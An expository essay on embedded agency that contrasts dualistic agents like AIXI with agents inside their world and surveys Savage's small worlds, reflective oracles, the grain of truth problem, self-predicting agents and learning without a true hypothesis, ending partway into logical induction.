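# How Limited Agents Should Learn in a World Larger Than Themselves

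## What it means for a limited agent to be part of a large world

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot, or a trading program. Every real agent runs on physical hardware, such as a brain or a chip, that holds a finite amount of information, works at a finite speed, and sits inside the world the agent is trying to predict and change. But in most mathematical theories of learning and choice, the agent stands apart from its environment and can think about it for as long as it likes. An *embedded agent* is part of its environment, made of the same material and subject to the same laws. The theory of embedded agency studies what good learning and good decisions are for such an agent.

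*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows how each possible game would respond to the buttons he presses. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, and her brain takes up a small part of it.

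Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic*. Their formal example is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it is a more powerful kind of object than any environment it considers. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, also usually treats agents as dualistic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation between agent and environment as the typical assumption when there is a single agent.

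Emmy breaks four assumptions that hold for Alexei:

- **Fixed channels.** Alexei's game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he can compare its outputs. Emmy has no such function, only a world that contains her and in which she takes one action.
- **Room for the whole world.** Emmy is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.
- **An agent that stays the same.** Emmy can reason about herself and change herself, and she has to worry about whether the changes help.
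- **An agent without parts.** Emmy consists of the same pieces as everything else, and some of her parts may work against others.

Only the lack of room is directly about size and resources. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by the same two researchers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes its consequences. An agent larger than its world can hold an exact model of that world, think through every course of action, and consider every candidate world when it is unsure. An embedded agent can do none of these in any straightforward way. Even a large memory could not hold a complete model, because the world includes the agent, and the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the agent.

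The other assumptions concern self-reference and the boundary of the agent, but they are also related to size. A world much larger than Emmy can contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which outputs are hers. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) uses scale to distinguish embedded agents from those in ordinary reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can in principle keep enlarging the agent until it has more capacity than its environment. An embedded agent can grow too, but the environment that contains it always has greater capacity.

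### Actions, rewards and regret

A toy example from *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) illustrates most of the standard vocabulary. An agent runs a service station with room for one customer. At each time step it chooses an *action*, fast or slow service, and then receives an *observation* of whether a customer arrived and whether one left. The *history* is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action after every possible history. One simple policy is "always serve fast". The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Here a customer pays one dollar on arrival, and fast service costs 50 cents per step.

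The *average reward* of a policy, written $\lambda_\pi$ for a policy $\pi$, is what it earns per step in the long run. Always serving fast earns 50 cents a step, which is the most any policy can earn at this station. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with some stated standard. Against a reference policy $\pi$, over $T$ steps with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_T$, it is

$$\text{Regret}_\pi(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\lambda_\pi - R_{t+1})\right],$$

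where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. An agent that averages 30 cents over 1,000 steps has a regret of 200 dollars against the always-fast policy. Against a policy that itself earns only 30 cents, the same agent has no regret at all. A regret figure therefore means little until one knows the standard, and it is not obvious what standard is fair to an agent with a small memory.

Dong and his co-authors also make the arrival rate depend on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, because slow service hurts the station's reputation. No single observation reveals that reputation. An environment is *partially observable* when the agent cannot determine the environment's underlying state from what it sees at one moment, as when a card player sees their own hand but not the deck. The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process. Its hidden state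 changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and the agent receives observations that give it partial information about that state.

*Bayesian updating* is the standard account of learning in such conditions. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior probability for each. On seeing evidence $e$, it revises the probability of each hypothesis $h$ by the rule

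$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that customers arrive in 90 percent of steps or in 50 percent. Observing one arrival raises the probability of the 90 percent hypothesis from 0.5 to about 0.64. This calculation is easy, but it assumes the agent can store all its hypotheses and work out how probable each one makes the evidence. Many of the guarantees for Bayesian learning also require *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and learning can go badly wrong without it.

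### Entropy and algorithmic complexity

To say how much an agent can hold, or how complicated its behaviour is, one needs a measure of information. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates entropy with a race between eight horses. Four of them win with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four with probability 1/64 each. If likelier winners get shorter codewords, from one bit for the favourite to six bits for each of the four least likely, reporting the winner takes two bits on average. With eight equally likely winners, it would take three. If one horse were certain to win, the entropy would be zero.

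*Algorithmic complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of symbols and then halts. It is defined for an individual string, whereas entropy is defined for a distribution. A program that outputs a thousand zeros needs little more than the number 1,000 and an instruction to repeat, but a program that outputs the record of a thousand coin flips almost certainly has to contain the flips. As Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, there are too few short programs for every string to have one. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The digits of π look as disorderly as coin flips, but they have low complexity because a short program can print them.

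The *conditional* algorithmic complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string when given another string as input. For a second copy of the thousand flips, given the first, it is close to zero. The choice of programming language changes these quantities by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. A more serious drawback is that no program can compute the algorithmic complexity of every string, so in practice people have to use a substitute, such as the size of a compressed file. When a computable distribution generates the strings, its entropy is roughly their expected algorithmic complexity.

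### Memory, computation and observation

The word "limits" covers at least three things, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

Memory is the most familiar limit. Dong and colleagues point out that a practical agent cannot keep an ever-growing history. Instead it keeps an *agent state*, which is everything it carries from one moment to the next, including its learned parameters. At each step it computes a new state from the old one, the latest action and observation, and perhaps some random numbers, and it loses whatever the new state leaves out. At the service station, their agent summarizes its situation in a single bit, which records whether a customer is present. It keeps no record of past service times, even though these drive future arrivals. In simulation it still learned that fast service brings more business, while two simpler agents stayed with slow service.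 An agent with a small memory cannot follow every policy, but it may still be able to learn a good one.

Computation per step is a separate limit. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) noted that it is odd to be uncertain about π, since a person could in principle settle any question about its digits by thinking hard enough. He saw this as a difficulty for his own theory of personal probability. Someone betting on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1967) called the problem entirely general. The theory leaves out the effort of thinking, because a Bayesian agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, a property called *logical omniscience*.

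A vast world can have a short description, just as π does, which complicates the claim that Emmy cannot store a single valid hypothesis about her world. MIRI concedes that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to infer their consequences only very approximately. Emmy cannot fit a detailed map of the world's current state in her head, and she cannot run the laws forward to get one.

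An agent is also limited in what it can observe. A card player with endless memory and unlimited time still cannot see the deck. Standard theory handles this limit well enough, and AIXI too knows its environment only through its observations, so partial observability does not by itself separate Emmy from Alexei. Memory can make up for some of what an agent cannot observe. An agent that remembered the last dozen service times could reconstruct the station's reputation, which a forgetful agent could not do. In the formal model of Lewandowski and colleagues, the embedded agent has all three limits, because the size of its internal state bounds both its memory and its computation, and it sees only part of the rest of the world. *Capacity* can therefore mean either the information an agent holds or the computation it does per step, and a result about one may not apply to the other.

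### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage had encountered the problem of size decades earlier. His 1954 book is a founding text of Bayesian decision theory, in which a person chooses the act with the highest expected utility under their own probabilities. In one of its examples, someone making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. There are two states of the world (the sixth egg is good or rotten) and three acts (break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away), so a table with six entries covers every outcome.

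Most of life does not fit in such a table, as Savage explained with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" stands for his theory, in which a person considers every possible state and every available policy, then decides once and for all. At the extreme, this means planning one's whole life now in the smallest detail, which he called "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers. Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complex to plan this way. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for what people do instead, which is to isolate a problem small enough for the first approach to work.

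A *small world* is a decision problem whose possibilities the agent can list in advance, and a *large world* is one too complex for that. When an agent simplifies a large world into a small one, a consequence in the small world is still a gamble in the large one. In another of Savage's examples, a man chooses between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars as if each were a definite outcome, but the convertible's value to him depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun and whether anyone in the family falls ill. Savage admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing small worlds well.

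The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, concludes that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds. On his reading, a person first asks what she would believe after every possible course of events, and adjusts these judgments until they are consistent. Bayes' rule can recover them all from a single prior only once they are consistent, so the hard thinking comes before she applies the rule. In a large world, she cannot consider every possible course of events. When something happens that she had never considered, like the credit crunch of 2007–2008, she may have good reason to rethink her beliefs and change them in ways that no updating of her old probabilities would produce.

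Savage's text supports only part of this. He objected that nobody could carry out the look-before-you-leap principle in full, but in the same passage he kept it as the proper subject of his book. He also analyzed small worlds as parts of a "grand world" in which the same theory holds, though he said he did so tongue in cheek. This leaves open whether Bayesian theory is the right ideal for a large world but unattainable there, or the wrong ideal. Binmore takes the second view, which later writers often attribute to Savage. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, contrast designing a soup can, where geometry yields a provably best answer, with designing a flight control system, where uncertainty about operating conditions undermines the idea of a best answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) likewise restricts expected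 utility maximization to small worlds and cites Savage for the restriction.

A world can be large because an agent cannot work through all the possibilities, or because the agent has not thought of some of them. Chess is large in the first sense, since its rules fix every possible position but no player can work through them all. Savage thought the game too big for his principle, whereas Binmore counts any game as a small world almost by definition, and both have a point. The credit crunch is an example of the second sense. Most people did not have it on their list of possibilities, so more computing over the same list would not have helped.

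In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, Savage's son Sam defends small models against critics who would give up on them (Savage, 2020). He agrees that nobody can model a large world the way they can model a small one, but argues that someone who wants to build an airliner learns more from a paper airplane that flies than from a handsome plastic model that does not. This is a fair defence of starting small, but it does not address what an agent should do when its small model stops working, which an embedded agent must expect to happen.

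Any theory of a limited agent must still answer two questions. The first is how to represent the agent's limits. The theory could treat them as a shortfall from an unlimited ideal, as a constraint that the theorist writes into the problem, or as a consequence of the agent's place in the world. The second is what the agent should aim for if it cannot list the possibilities in advance or count on ever finding the best policy.

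## Placing an ideal, unlimited reasoner inside the world

One approach to an agent's limits is to define perfect reasoning first, then find a way to fit a perfect reasoner into the world it reasons about, and deal with finite memory and speed afterwards. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, accept that real agents have finite computing resources, but defend the perfect Bayesian reasoner as a first approximation that is simple enough to analyse.

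The main argument for this order of work is that a limited agent needs something to approximate. A chess program that searches ten moves ahead is a cut-down version of one that searches to the end of the game. Because programmers know what the full search is, they know what the shorter one leaves out and how to use a faster computer. Without a definition of perfect play, they could say only that one program tends to beat another. Regret also can't be defined without a standard to compare the agent's performance against.

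Another argument for the ideal is that it helps separate two problems. Real agents are both limited and part of their world, so when a theory of them fails, it is hard to know which fact is the cause. If a perfect reasoner inside the world still runs into trouble, the cause cannot be a lack of computing power. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI partly as a foil, but they also value its clarity. They feel that they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

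### How AIXI learns and plans

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as an attempt at a formal gold standard for general intelligence, with almost no free parameters. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, made up of an observation and a reward $r_t$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after any history $h_{<t}$ and action $a_t$.

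AIXI's prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of sequence prediction. It gives each environment the weight

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the environment's algorithmic complexity. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, but no environment in the class gets a weight of zero. The agent then updates these weights by Bayes' rule,

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \mid a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \mid a_{<t})},$$

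where $\xi$ is the *mixture*, the weighted average of what all the environments predict:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13. The first starts with eight times the weight of the second. If the second assigns twice as much probability as the first to each percept the agent receives, their weights are equal after three steps, and after ten steps the second has 128 times the weight of the first.

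If the true environment is in the class, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history the agent experiences, even if the environment changes over time. Learning is fast when the environment is simple. If the true environment has a 100-bit description, AIXI's total prediction loss exceeds that of an agent that knew the truth from the start by at most about 100 bits, however long it runs.

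To choose an action, AIXI looks ahead to some horizon $m$ and assumes that it will also choose well at every later step:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \dots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}, a_{t:m}).$$

The sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the agent's best reply, working backwards from the last step. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, a horizon of 20 steps already gives $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible futures. (Knowledge-seeking versions of AIXI keep this machinery and replace the reward.)

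### Two AIXI agents in one world

AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Such a program outputs increasing estimates that converge to the true probability, but nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. The mixture $\xi$ belongs to this class, but AIXI does not. To choose between two actions, AIXI must know which has the higher value. Estimates from below cannot settle this, because the lower estimate may still rise above the other.

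This is harmless when AIXI plays a computable game alone. But suppose two AIXI agents play *Matching Pennies*. Each shows heads or tails, and the first agent wins a dollar if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. To the first agent, the second is part of the environment. No environment in the first agent's class contains an AIXI agent, so none of its hypotheses is true, and the second agent has the same problem. They may still predict each other fairly well, but the convergence theorem no longer guarantees that either will.

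Adding the missing hypothesis does not help, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. If the first agent adds the second's policy to its class of hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its policy may change too. The second agent must then add that new policy, which may change the second agent's behaviour, and so on. The loop stops only if the class already contains the best policies for agents who believe in that class. Finding such a class is the *grain of truth problem*, which game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. They proved that if Bayesian players in a repeated game all give some probability to one another's actual strategies, their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Finding a large class of strategies that meets this condition was much harder.

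*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how easily a class of policies can stop containing its own best responses. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each does better by defecting. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and will defect forever after. The best response to any such belief is another policy of the same kind, so the class contains its own best responses. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

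More computing power would not solve the problem. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine two players of Matching Pennies who have unlimited computing power and know each other's source code. If each tries to simulate the other, neither ever finishes. If each could foresee the other's definite choice, whichever player was about to lose would switch, so no pair of definite choices is consistent. Even a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program eventually stops, would not be enough, because it cannot in general predict programs that use the oracle. This supports the case for studying ideal agents, since it shows that the difficulty of mutual prediction is not just a result of limited computing power.

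### Letting the environment compute the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring gave up the separation between agent and environment altogether. According to *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), they wanted a more realistic framework than AIXI's, which assumes perfect memory, enormous computing resources and an agent that cannot modify itself. In their framework the environment computes the agent and limits its resources. At each step it produces an agent program, which may be the old program, an improved one or a damaged one. The value of a sequence of agents $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t$ is

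$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t}) \left[\gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces a given next agent, $u$ is the utility of the sequence so far, and $\gamma$ gives less weight to later steps. The best agent is the starting program $\pi_1$ with the highest value.

This formula can easily represent both brain damage and self-improvement, which AIXI's cannot. The difficulty is $\rho$, which stands for the laws of the whole universe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework makes no assumption about what the agent observes, so it has no method for computing $\rho$. Orseau and Ring wrote that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. They also had to cap the length of the starting program, since the best one might otherwise be infinitely long.

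Wyeth and Hutter discuss the most extreme version, in which the agent is only some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. They agree that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Their doubt is reasonable, because although someone who already knew the laws of the universe could use the formula to rank starting programs, it gives the agent inside no way to learn those laws.

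### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues kept the perfect Bayesian reasoner but let it consult a *reflective oracle*. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query for answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can query the same oracle. Every question has the form "Does program $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

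The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

A player can use such an oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

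$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}.$$

If action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 0 is worth 0.6, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.6. This is more than one half, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes action 1. In Matching Pennies, each player's program runs a model of the world that contains the other player, who consults the same oracle. The only consistent answers are fair coin flips for both players, which is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. They also proved that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle.

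Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class contains every environment that a randomized program with a reflective oracle can generate. Some programs may never halt, which leaves part of their probability unassigned, and the oracle assigns it. The Bayesian mixture over this class is itself in the class, and a program with the oracle can compute the best policies. *Reflective AIXI*, which uses these environments as its hypotheses, can therefore meet another agent like itself and still have the true environment among them.

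An agent can act badly even when the truth is among its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues show this with a version of Matching Pennies in which the players do not know what game they are in. Each has a *dogmatic* prior, which makes it nearly certain that leaving a particular routine would mean zero reward forever. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Both players are Bayes-optimal given their priors. The second could easily do better, but it expects to lose all future reward if it deviates, so it never tries and never learns that this belief is wrong.

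*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. The randomness makes the agent explore. Leike and colleagues proved that such agents approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment with several agents, even if they don't know the environment at the start. Because an agent that departs from Bayes-optimal choice can do better in the long run, Bayes-optimality is a questionable definition of perfect reasoning. The ideal also depends on the prior, so advice to approximate it must also specify a prior.

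*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves the case that Kalai and Lehrer asked about, in which ordinary Bayesian players know the game. The 2016 paper had concentrated on Thompson sampling and had not fully proved this case.

It also answers an objection that Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised in 2001. A rational player randomizes only when two actions are worth exactly the same. Tiny random changes to the payoffs break these ties, so the players stop randomizing and can no longer act rationally while also learning to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the result depend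 on an oracle that keeps the players exactly indifferent between the actions.

They concede that it is hard to justify assuming that all players share one oracle, but suggest that this might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent that predicts itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI has hypotheses only about what lies outside it. An agent that is part of the world could also predict its own actions. The most direct version is *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had generated both. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove it. They used a very simple environment in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint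 AIXI never becomes reliably confident of the next percept, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts shrinks to zero.

The result covers only action sequences that an adversary has picked and that no program can compute. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions, so nobody knows whether it would learn well from its own behaviour. Solomonoff's probabilities add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

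*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. It plans one step ahead and predicts what it will do after that. Its convergence results assume that the agent's true policy is among the policies it considers. The original paper did not construct a class of policies for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using a reflective oracle.

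*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with this kind of self-reference. Its agent has hypotheses about *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs on its own action and then on the percept that follows, so it treats its actions as evidence about the rest of the world, including other agents that may resemble it.

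A prisoner's dilemma between two similar agents shows the effect. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent assigns a probability of 40 percent to a universe in which both cooperate, 40 percent to one in which both defect, and 10 percent to each of the two mixed cases. Cooperating would rule out the universes in which it defects, leaving an 80 percent chance that the other player also cooperates and an expected payoff of 2.4. Defecting has an expected payoff of 1.8 by the same reasoning, so the agent cooperates. An ordinary dualistic agent would defect, because it holds the other player's choice fixed while comparing its own options, and defecting has the higher payoff whatever the other player chooses.

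The embedded agent follows *evidential* decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would indicate about the world, rather than *causal* decision theory, which ranks them by what they would bring about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential approach because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal interventions. These practical reasons do not show that causal reasoning is a mistake for an agent inside the world.

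The paper's deeper argument is that a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so Solomonoff's prior gives it more weight. The agent can therefore reasonably expect others to behave as it does. But a causal decision theorist can share that expectation and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

The paper also proposes an alternative to Nash equilibrium called a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how similar the other agents are to it. Agents whose hypotheses include the truth converge to an approximate equilibrium of this kind. An *embedded equilibrium* is stricter because it depends on the agents' true similarities, and agents reach it only under further conditions. Twins can cooperate in either kind of equilibrium, whereas both defect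 in the Nash equilibrium.

To ensure that the truth is among the hypotheses, the paper constructs a *reflective universal inductor*, a Solomonoff-style mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. A typical query is whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above $p$ after a certain history. By the existence theorem, every universal prior that a program can approximate from below has an oracle that answers these queries correctly and randomizes only when the probability is exactly $p$.

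The inductor stays closer to Solomonoff's original theory than a reflective oracle does, because it leaves out the probability of programs that never halt, while a reflective oracle distributes that probability arbitrarily. But the inductor's programs can query their oracle only a limited number of times, so its agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead. Agents with a reflective oracle can plan over an infinite horizon, and a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors.

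### What the repairs cost

Emmy is small as well as self-referential. Hutter's main concession to finite resources is *AIXI-tl*, a version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per decision, so a decision takes roughly $t \times 2^l$ steps. A 100-bit program holds about as much information as a dozen characters of text, but there are $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, such programs. A computer that ran $10^{18}$ of them every second would take about 40,000 years to make a single decision, and each additional bit would double that time.

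AIXI-tl does not solve the problem of self-reference either. It considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps, but it needs about $2^l$ times as many steps itself. If two of these agents meet, each runs too slowly to be among the programs the other considers. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and limiting the agent in this way does not change that.

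Reflective oracles solve the problem of self-reference, but no real agent could compute one. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is *limit computable*, which means that a program can print provisional answers that eventually settle on the right ones. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an advantage over AIXI because one can stop the program at any time and use its current answers. The program builds tables that give each of the first $k$ queries a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It checks each table by running the relevant machines for $k$ steps, then extends the table if it is consistent and backtracks if it is not. For just ten queries there are $1025^{10}$ possible tables, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. The search need not visit all of them, but because reflective oracles are not computable, no general procedure can determine when the answers have become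 final.

Wyeth and Hutter otherwise think highly of reflective AIXI, but they call its unlimited computation its main limitation, and a serious one. They add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, which is a large omission in a theory of agents like Emmy. She might rebuild herself to think faster, but an agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from doing so.

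The reflective universal inductor does not reduce the computation required either, since even an agent that plans one step ahead needs a mixture over all programs. Of the repairs, only Orseau and Ring's framework limits the agent's own computation, because the environment has to run it. Whoever has to find the best starting program must then do the demanding computation instead.

The ideal describes what an agent could do with unlimited resources, but it doesn't follow that imitating it is the best use of limited ones. Its defenders can answer that nobody meant to run it and that a limit can still guide practice, but the comparison with chess supports them less than it seems to. A chess program usually plays better with each extra move of search, so even a shallow search is useful. An AIXI-tl agent limited to programs of at most 20 bits considers about two million of them, and hardly any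 could describe an ordinary world. It might well do worse than the service-station agent, which has a single bit of memory and isn't a reduced version of AIXI.

The grain of truth results also work by putting the truth back among the agent's hypotheses. An agent whose hypotheses must fit in a small memory may never be able to include the truth among them. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are attempts to remove the need to include it.

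## Learning when none of the agent's hypotheses is true

Even before it observes anything, an agent that is a small part of its world can expect realizability to fail, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) regard this as the normal condition of an advanced agent in the real world. If they are right, learning theory needs guarantees that hold even when this happens.

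### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches someone flip a fair coin, but can consider only two hypotheses: that heads has a probability of 0.6, or that it has a probability of 0.4. It starts out thinking them equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, every flip moves the odds up or down by the same amount:

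$$\ln \frac{P(0.6 \mid e)}{P(0.4 \mid e)} \approx 0.405 \times (\text{heads} - \text{tails}).$$

Because the coin is fair, the log-odds follow a random walk. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which gives odds of nearly 58 to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis. After 10,000 flips, they typically differ by about 100, and the odds are around $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. The agent becomes almost certain of one hypothesis even though both are equally wrong. But the random walk returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent keeps switching which hypothesis it favours, although the waits between switches tend to get longer.

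Even when all of an agent's hypotheses are false, Bayesian theory limits how much worse its predictions can be than those of any one hypothesis. MIRI suggests thinking of the hypotheses as experts and of their probabilities as the agent's trust in them. If the penalty for a prediction is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what happened, the agent's total penalty exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $\log_2(1/P(h))$, where $P(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$. In the coin example this is one bit, however many flips there are and whatever produces them. The same bound applies to AIXI, which predicts almost as well as any computable predictor even in a world that no program could generate.

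But the bound only compares the agent with its own hypotheses. Both hypotheses do worse than the truth by about 0.03 bits per flip, so in the long run the agent does too. Its probabilities are also badly calibrated, because it keeps assigning close to 60 or 40 percent to an event that happens half the time. Suppose a bookmaker charges 55 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and the same for one that pays a dollar on tails. Whenever the agent is confident in one hypothesis, it buys the matching ticket and expects to gain about 5 cents, but on average it loses 5 cents. If it switches to the other hypothesis, it buys the other ticket and has the same average loss. According to MIRI, an agent without a true hypothesis may also make arbitrarily bad estimates of averages and misjudge hidden variables or what causes what.

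Choosing actions is even harder than predicting, because an agent sees only what followed from the action it took. A forecaster sees the next coin flip whatever it predicted, so it can score every hypothesis on it. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, while the bound on its predictions does not.

The coin problem is easy to fix by adding the hypothesis that heads has a probability of 0.5, but mathematics has no such fix. MIRI points out that no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, such as arithmetic. Any prior that a real reasoner could compute therefore lacks a correct hypothesis, and the reasoner's beliefs swing wildly if it simply updates on each theorem it proves.

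### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the requirement that beliefs come from a prior with the requirement that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against them. The idea comes from the *Dutch book* argument for probability theory, which holds that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. The bettors' computing power has to be limited because a bookmaker may always know a theorem that the person doesn't, so only a logically omniscient person could be safe from every Dutch book.

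In the logical induction framework, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 each day for every sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75 percent. A *deductive process*, such as a theorem prover, outputs a growing list of proven sentences. The reasoner has to price sentences sensibly long before their proofs appear.

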